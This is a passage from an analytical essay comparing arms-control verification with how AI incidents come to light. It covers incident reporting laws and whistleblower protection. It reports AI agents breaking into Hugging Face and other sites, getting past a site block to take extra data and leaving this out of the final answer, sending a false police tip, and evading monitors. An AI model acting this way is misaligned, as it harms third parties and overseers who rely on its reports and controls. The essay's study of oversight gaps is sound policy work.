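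Biopreparat's civilian label had the same effect, because it explained both the factories and the imported equipment. Pasechnik's evidence was more independent.

The length of the program matters just as much. With five independent methods, a program that lasts three years has a 96 percent chance of discovery, but one that lasts four months has only a 31 percent chance. These figures assume that the chance of discovery is the same in any given month, but it may be highest during construction.

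The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide use more than 0.1 megawatts. A method that wrongly flagged 1 percent of them would flag 100 to 300 innocent sites, and investigators might have to visit them all to find one secret program. Acting without a visit can be disastrous. In an example Lewis gives, the United States mistakenly bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons.

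### Would governments accept this?

Monitoring that would catch cheating could also help spies. Daley summarises Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the monitoring states need in order to trust each other may also help them win a later war. An inspector who counts chips and measures their use could learn how quickly a country can expand its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for the army.

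Daley thinks better technology could make this worse. If AI helps inspectors find cheating in power records, it also helps them work out a laboratory's schedule from the same records. The inspected country may then release less data, which leaves more doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to ask for more access. He proposes systems that reveal only whether a country has complied and let that country check what the inspectors have kept, but he admits nobody knows whether such systems would withstand a determined state.

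Pfizer's alarm at the Russian visits of 1994 supports this concern. AI companies may have more to lose, because a competitor could use a stolen model immediately.

Technology cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable, either. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Scientists could say how often an earthquake might look like a bomb, but not how many inspections were enough. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

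Lewis considers calls for an AI agreement premature. He argues that an agreement requires the major powers to see the same danger and want to act on it, and that in AI they do not. He also suspects that China might use negotiations to slow the United States down. He would rather amend existing treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention.

Lewis's doubts about political will are serious, because many technical proposals take it for granted. Scher and Thiergart, for example, assume substantial support from political leaders in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). If Lewis is right, their methods might work and still go unused.

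But governments can prepare to verify an agreement before one exists. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and its work later went into the treaty that bans all nuclear tests. Governments that wait for a crisis to create the political will may then need several more years to build the equipment. Even without a treaty, they have reason to look for secret AI programs and can use satellites and spies to do it.

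Compliance with Lewis's alternative, an amendment to the Biological Weapons Convention banning the use of AI to design biological weapons, would be hard to check because the convention still has no inspection system. Governments would have to trust one another's word about work that could take place on any large computer.

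## How AI incidents come to light, and who can report them

The anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk could not stay entirely secret because people outside the facility fell ill. AI accidents mostly affect computers, and the owner of a computer may not notice an intruder or may not know where it came from. In 2026 several companies admitted that their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had done things nobody had authorised. These companies worked fairly openly, so their accidents should have been easier to discover than accidents inside a secret AI program.

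### Who noticed first

| Event in 2026 | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | About 20 July, after earlier warning signs | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI's agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | Apparently OpenAI | Unclear; it told the government on 10 September | After the government was told |
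| OpenAI's model takes hospital data from a government site, 17 June | OpenAI | 13 August | 15 October |
| OpenAI's agents fill a German wiki with posts | Unclear | Weeks before the public | 4 September |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests, from April | Apparently Anthropic | Unclear | 30 July |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July | Apparently Anthropic | Unclear | 9 October |
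| Google's incident, May | Unclear | Unclear | September, after a press report |
| Unidentified agents try to enter a Canadian government site, 28 May and 9 June | Transluce, an outside research group | No developer confirmed | 28 September |

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, is the only victim in the table known to have detected the agents itself. It contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and published a warning without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

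OpenAI seems to have learned of its role in the attack partly by chance. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, worked out the sequence of events from a company presentation. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because of the attack.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models in testing reach the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI's technical report also describes agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May and causing an outage in early July. Like the satellite pictures of roadblocks around Compound 19, these signs are easier to interpret in hindsight.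 But OpenAI's staff had the advantage of knowing which models they were testing and what those models were supposed to do.

Other outsiders had evidence of an incident without recognising it. Anthropic's model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, offering information about an unsolved murder. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that the message was marked as spam and never reached the police. Treating a false tip this way was sensible, but it left the only outside trace of the incident in a spam folder. The public heard about it 83 days later from Anthropic.

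Hardly anyone was left to notice the agents on the German wiki, which had received about 20 edits in ten years before they added some 17,000 posts. The Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published its findings on 4 September, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not told the public.

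The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misalignment, its term for a system pursuing goals its developers did not set, and had already shared similar cases. That classification is fair as far as harm goes, since nobody depended on the wiki, but it left OpenAI to decide which of its own accidents to disclose.

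Identifying who was responsible for an incident can be much harder than finding traces of it. Transluce found failed attempts to hack into Library and Archives Canada that resembled the activity of OpenAI's agents, but it could not confidently attribute the attempts to them. The Canadian government found no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

### Incidents that only the developer could find

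The hospital data case had no obvious outside witness. During training, OpenAI asked a model for one year of statistics from a government website. The site blocked access, but the model got around the block and took 24 years of data. It did not mention this in its final answer. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA vulneraron sitios y gastaron fondos* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the incident 57 days later, when it reran its monitoring system on old training records. OpenAI told the public 63 days after that.

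Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two of the incidents it published that week as critical. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, OpenAI also had another AI model check the work on the hospital task, and that model marked some answers right and others wrong but did not consistently flag the unauthorised access.

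The attack on Hugging Face probably led to the discovery of many of these quieter cases, because it gave OpenAI a strong reason to search its records and outside researchers a reason to look for similar activity elsewhere. On 16 September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported the first results of OpenAI's new disclosure process. By mid-October, OpenAI's public page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May and June.

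The public list is still far from complete. Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations* reports that OpenAI has notified more than a hundred organisations and is reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data, which will take months. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of these may turn out to be harmless, so the figure is a better measure of the size of the search than of the number of accidents.

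The best count so far comes from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, which alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) puts the number the company had made public at 27, about a third as many. The two numbers may not be comparable, because one published report could cover several losses of control. No court has tested the allegations, and an OpenAI spokesman told reporters that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

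The complaint also describes agents gaining high-level access to OpenAI's internal systems. An accident like that has no outside victim. If it happened in a company's secret program, the evidence would be in the company's records and the memories of a few engineers.

Investigators therefore need the company to keep its records and hand them over. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers retain activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. At present the company largely decides what outsiders see. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). That period excluded the warning signs in May and June.

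In November OpenAI announced a broader trial in which METR, Transluce and two other groups will examine its models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that one of the groups, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. British and American inspectors accepted similar limits at Soviet laboratories in 1991. OpenAI has already admitted there is something to find, which gives the AI evaluators an advantage over those inspectors.

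### What companies must report

California and New York have laws on reporting serious AI incidents, and the European Union has both a law and a code of practice that companies can sign.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | RAISE Act | AI Act and its code of practice |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties for developers of general models since August 2025 |
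| Deadline for the company | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm |
| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and national authorities |
| Protection for employees | A special rule for some safety staff, plus general state law | General state law | EU whistleblower directive |

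The deadlines are short compared with the delays of 2026, but they apply only to incidents that meet the legal definitions. California's law covers four kinds of incident. The first is death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model, and the second is death or injury after a developer loses control of one. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars of damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

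The Sverdlovsk leak, with 66 known deaths, would have passed the threshold of 50. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fitted the fourth definition, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. California brought its lawsuit under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older and not specific to AI.

A company's duties under Europe's rules mostly begin when it puts a model on the market, and The Next Web doubts that they cover a model that never left the laboratory. OpenAI wrote in August that an internal research model had been mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A secret program would also be developing models that nobody outside is meant to use, so the rules might not cover those either. The misuse of the German wiki falls outside the rules for a different reason, because it was neither a serious breach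 nor a serious harm.

Even a report that a company files on time may not reach the public. European authorities receive the reports in confidence. California exempts them from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency office will publish only a yearly summary without names. Confidentiality is reasonable because a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit, but it also prevents journalists and rival companies from using the reports to check whether a developer is telling the truth. California also lets members of the public report incidents to the same office, an option that would have suited Hugging Face.

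More rules may follow. The British government is considering compulsory incident reports in a cybersecurity bill. In the US Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, put forward a draft in June that would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting their bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only weaker state laws and require more incident reporting, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Which state laws the bill overrides matters a great deal while the states have the only binding American rules on reporting AI incidents. The agreement the White House reached with AI companies in September is voluntary.

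### What an employee may report

California's AI law protects only those whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. It would not cover an engineer in another role who learned that her employer had hidden a serious loss of control. Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act if they have good reason to believe that the company is breaking the AI law or creating a specific and substantial danger of a catastrophe. The company may not punish them for reporting or use a confidentiality agreement to stop them. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel.

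If she works on something else, such as cooling equipment, she has to rely on the general whistleblower law, which protects Californian employees who tell the authorities about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. That law is of little use if the company has done something dangerous but legal. Contractors are in an even weaker position, and they are often the people who install the chips and maintain the buildings.

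New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rule of its own, but the state's labour law protects employees, former employees and many contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken. They must usually try to tell their employer first.

The European directive is the broadest of the three. Since August 2026 it has protected people, including contractors and former staff, who report violations of the AI Act. They can go directly to the authorities, and they can go to the press if the authorities fail to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public. An engineer in San Francisco could also write to the AI Office in Brussels, but if her employer fired her for it, European law would do little to help her get her job back.

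These protections address problems that AI company employees have already faced. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who left in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press reported it. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

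A right against retaliation is also hard to enforce. Sayidali and colleagues mention a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and coworkers thinking of speaking up may conclude that it is risky whichever account is true.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill some of the gaps. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would cover current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger. The bill offers no reward, unlike the scheme for people who report securities fraud. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025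 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November. If Congress does not pass it before the new session begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Secret government work

These laws offer little to someone inside a classified program. California's definition of a catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the whistleblower directive does not override the rules on classified information.

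An American with a security clearance can report wrongdoing to an inspector general or, through set procedures, to the intelligence committees of Congress. Giving classified information to a newspaper can be a crime. This system may work well when a few officials are hiding something from their superiors, but it works badly when the superiors approved the program and the committees accept their reasons, because everyone the employee can legally tell already knows.

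An employee of a Soviet weapons institute could not lawfully report a treaty violation to anyone. The American arrangement is clearly better, but neither system would pass the complaint to other governments, even though they are the ones entitled to know whether a treaty partner is cheating. Pasechnik's evidence reached Britain only because he broke Soviet law.

### Do open societies find hidden dangers sooner?

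One argument in favour is that the press, the courts and the right to leave give outsiders several separate chances to learn about a danger. All three had some effect in 2026. Google confirmed its incident after a press report. California's investigators obtained a count of more than 80 losses of control, although they complain that OpenAI sent them little else except public material and some redacted messages. Kokotajlo could resign and talk to reporters the same week, whereas Pasechnik had to wait for permission to travel.

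Lawsuits can also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state based its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. A company that had published nothing would have given prosecutors less evidence. OpenAI's lawyers may therefore advise against disclosing the next incident, unless the penalty for hiding it is clearly larger than the penalty for the incident itself.

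Most of these examples also concern private companies. Armies in open societies have kept dangerous work from the public too, and an accident in the United States shows how they can respond when something goes wrong.

In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died or fell ill in Skull Valley, Utah, near the Dugway Proving Ground, where the US Army tested chemical and biological weapons. The harm was obvious to ranchers, but the Army at first denied having carried out any test that could have caused it. On 21 March Senator Frank Moss of Utah released a Pentagon document showing that the Army had tested the nerve agent VX in the open air on 13 March, just before the sheep began to die.

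The Army compensated the ranchers but did not accept blame. In 1970 its own researchers wrote that the evidence for nerve agent poisoning was beyond dispute, but the public did not see their report until the *Salt Lake Tribune* obtained it in 1998.

Dugway is probably the closest American parallel to Sverdlovsk. In both cases an army released something deadly by accident, animals died downwind and officials denied responsibility, but the Soviet denial could last much longer. In the American case, a senator who wanted votes from ranchers obtained the main fact in eight days. More than 12 years passed before Larisa Mishustina, a member of parliament, could write to Yeltsin on behalf of the Sverdlovsk families.

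Openness helped much less when a military test left no visible victims. In 1950 the US Navy sprayed bacteria that it believed harmless over San Francisco to study the city's vulnerability to attack. Hundreds of thousands of people breathed them in without knowing it. The press and the courts were free throughout, but no reporter knew there was anything to investigate, and the public learned of the test only in 1976, when *Newsday* reported it. That 26-year delay was not much shorter than the 30 years that passed before anyone abroad heard of the smallpox outbreak in Aralsk.

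### The cases missing from the table

The known delays of 2026 are short compared with these. The longest one in the table that can be calculated exactly is 123 days, for the first attempt on the Canadian site. But the table can include only incidents that someone has revealed, so at the beginning of December 2026 no incident from that year could have a known delay of more than 11 months. If a company had an accident in April 2026 and hid it for as long as the Soviet Union and Russia hid the truth about Sverdlovsk, the public would not hear about it until 2039.

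The same problem affects comparisons between countries. No Chinese company appears in the table. Suppose American and Chinese companies each had 100 incidents in a year, and the public learned of 30 of the American ones and two of the Chinese ones. A reader who counted reports would think American companies were 15 times as dangerous. If the Chinese companies had instead had 1,000 incidents, the same rate of disclosure would produce only 20 reports, still fewer than the 30 from American companies.

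Meselson's team tested its list of anthrax victims by checking how many names from other sources were already on it. A prosecutor with a company's confidential list of incidents could estimate some of what is missing from it in the same way, using cases that outside researchers had found independently. If the researchers had found ten cases and the list contained eight of them, it would probably be about 80 percent complete, and a list of 80 incidents would imply a true total of about 100.

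Outsiders cannot find accidents that leave no trace outside the company, so the method would miss them. It also needs someone with the legal power to obtain the confidential list. California has tried to get one from OpenAI and says the company refused to provide details of all the incidents it knows about. A state prosecutor could not request such a list for a classified program.
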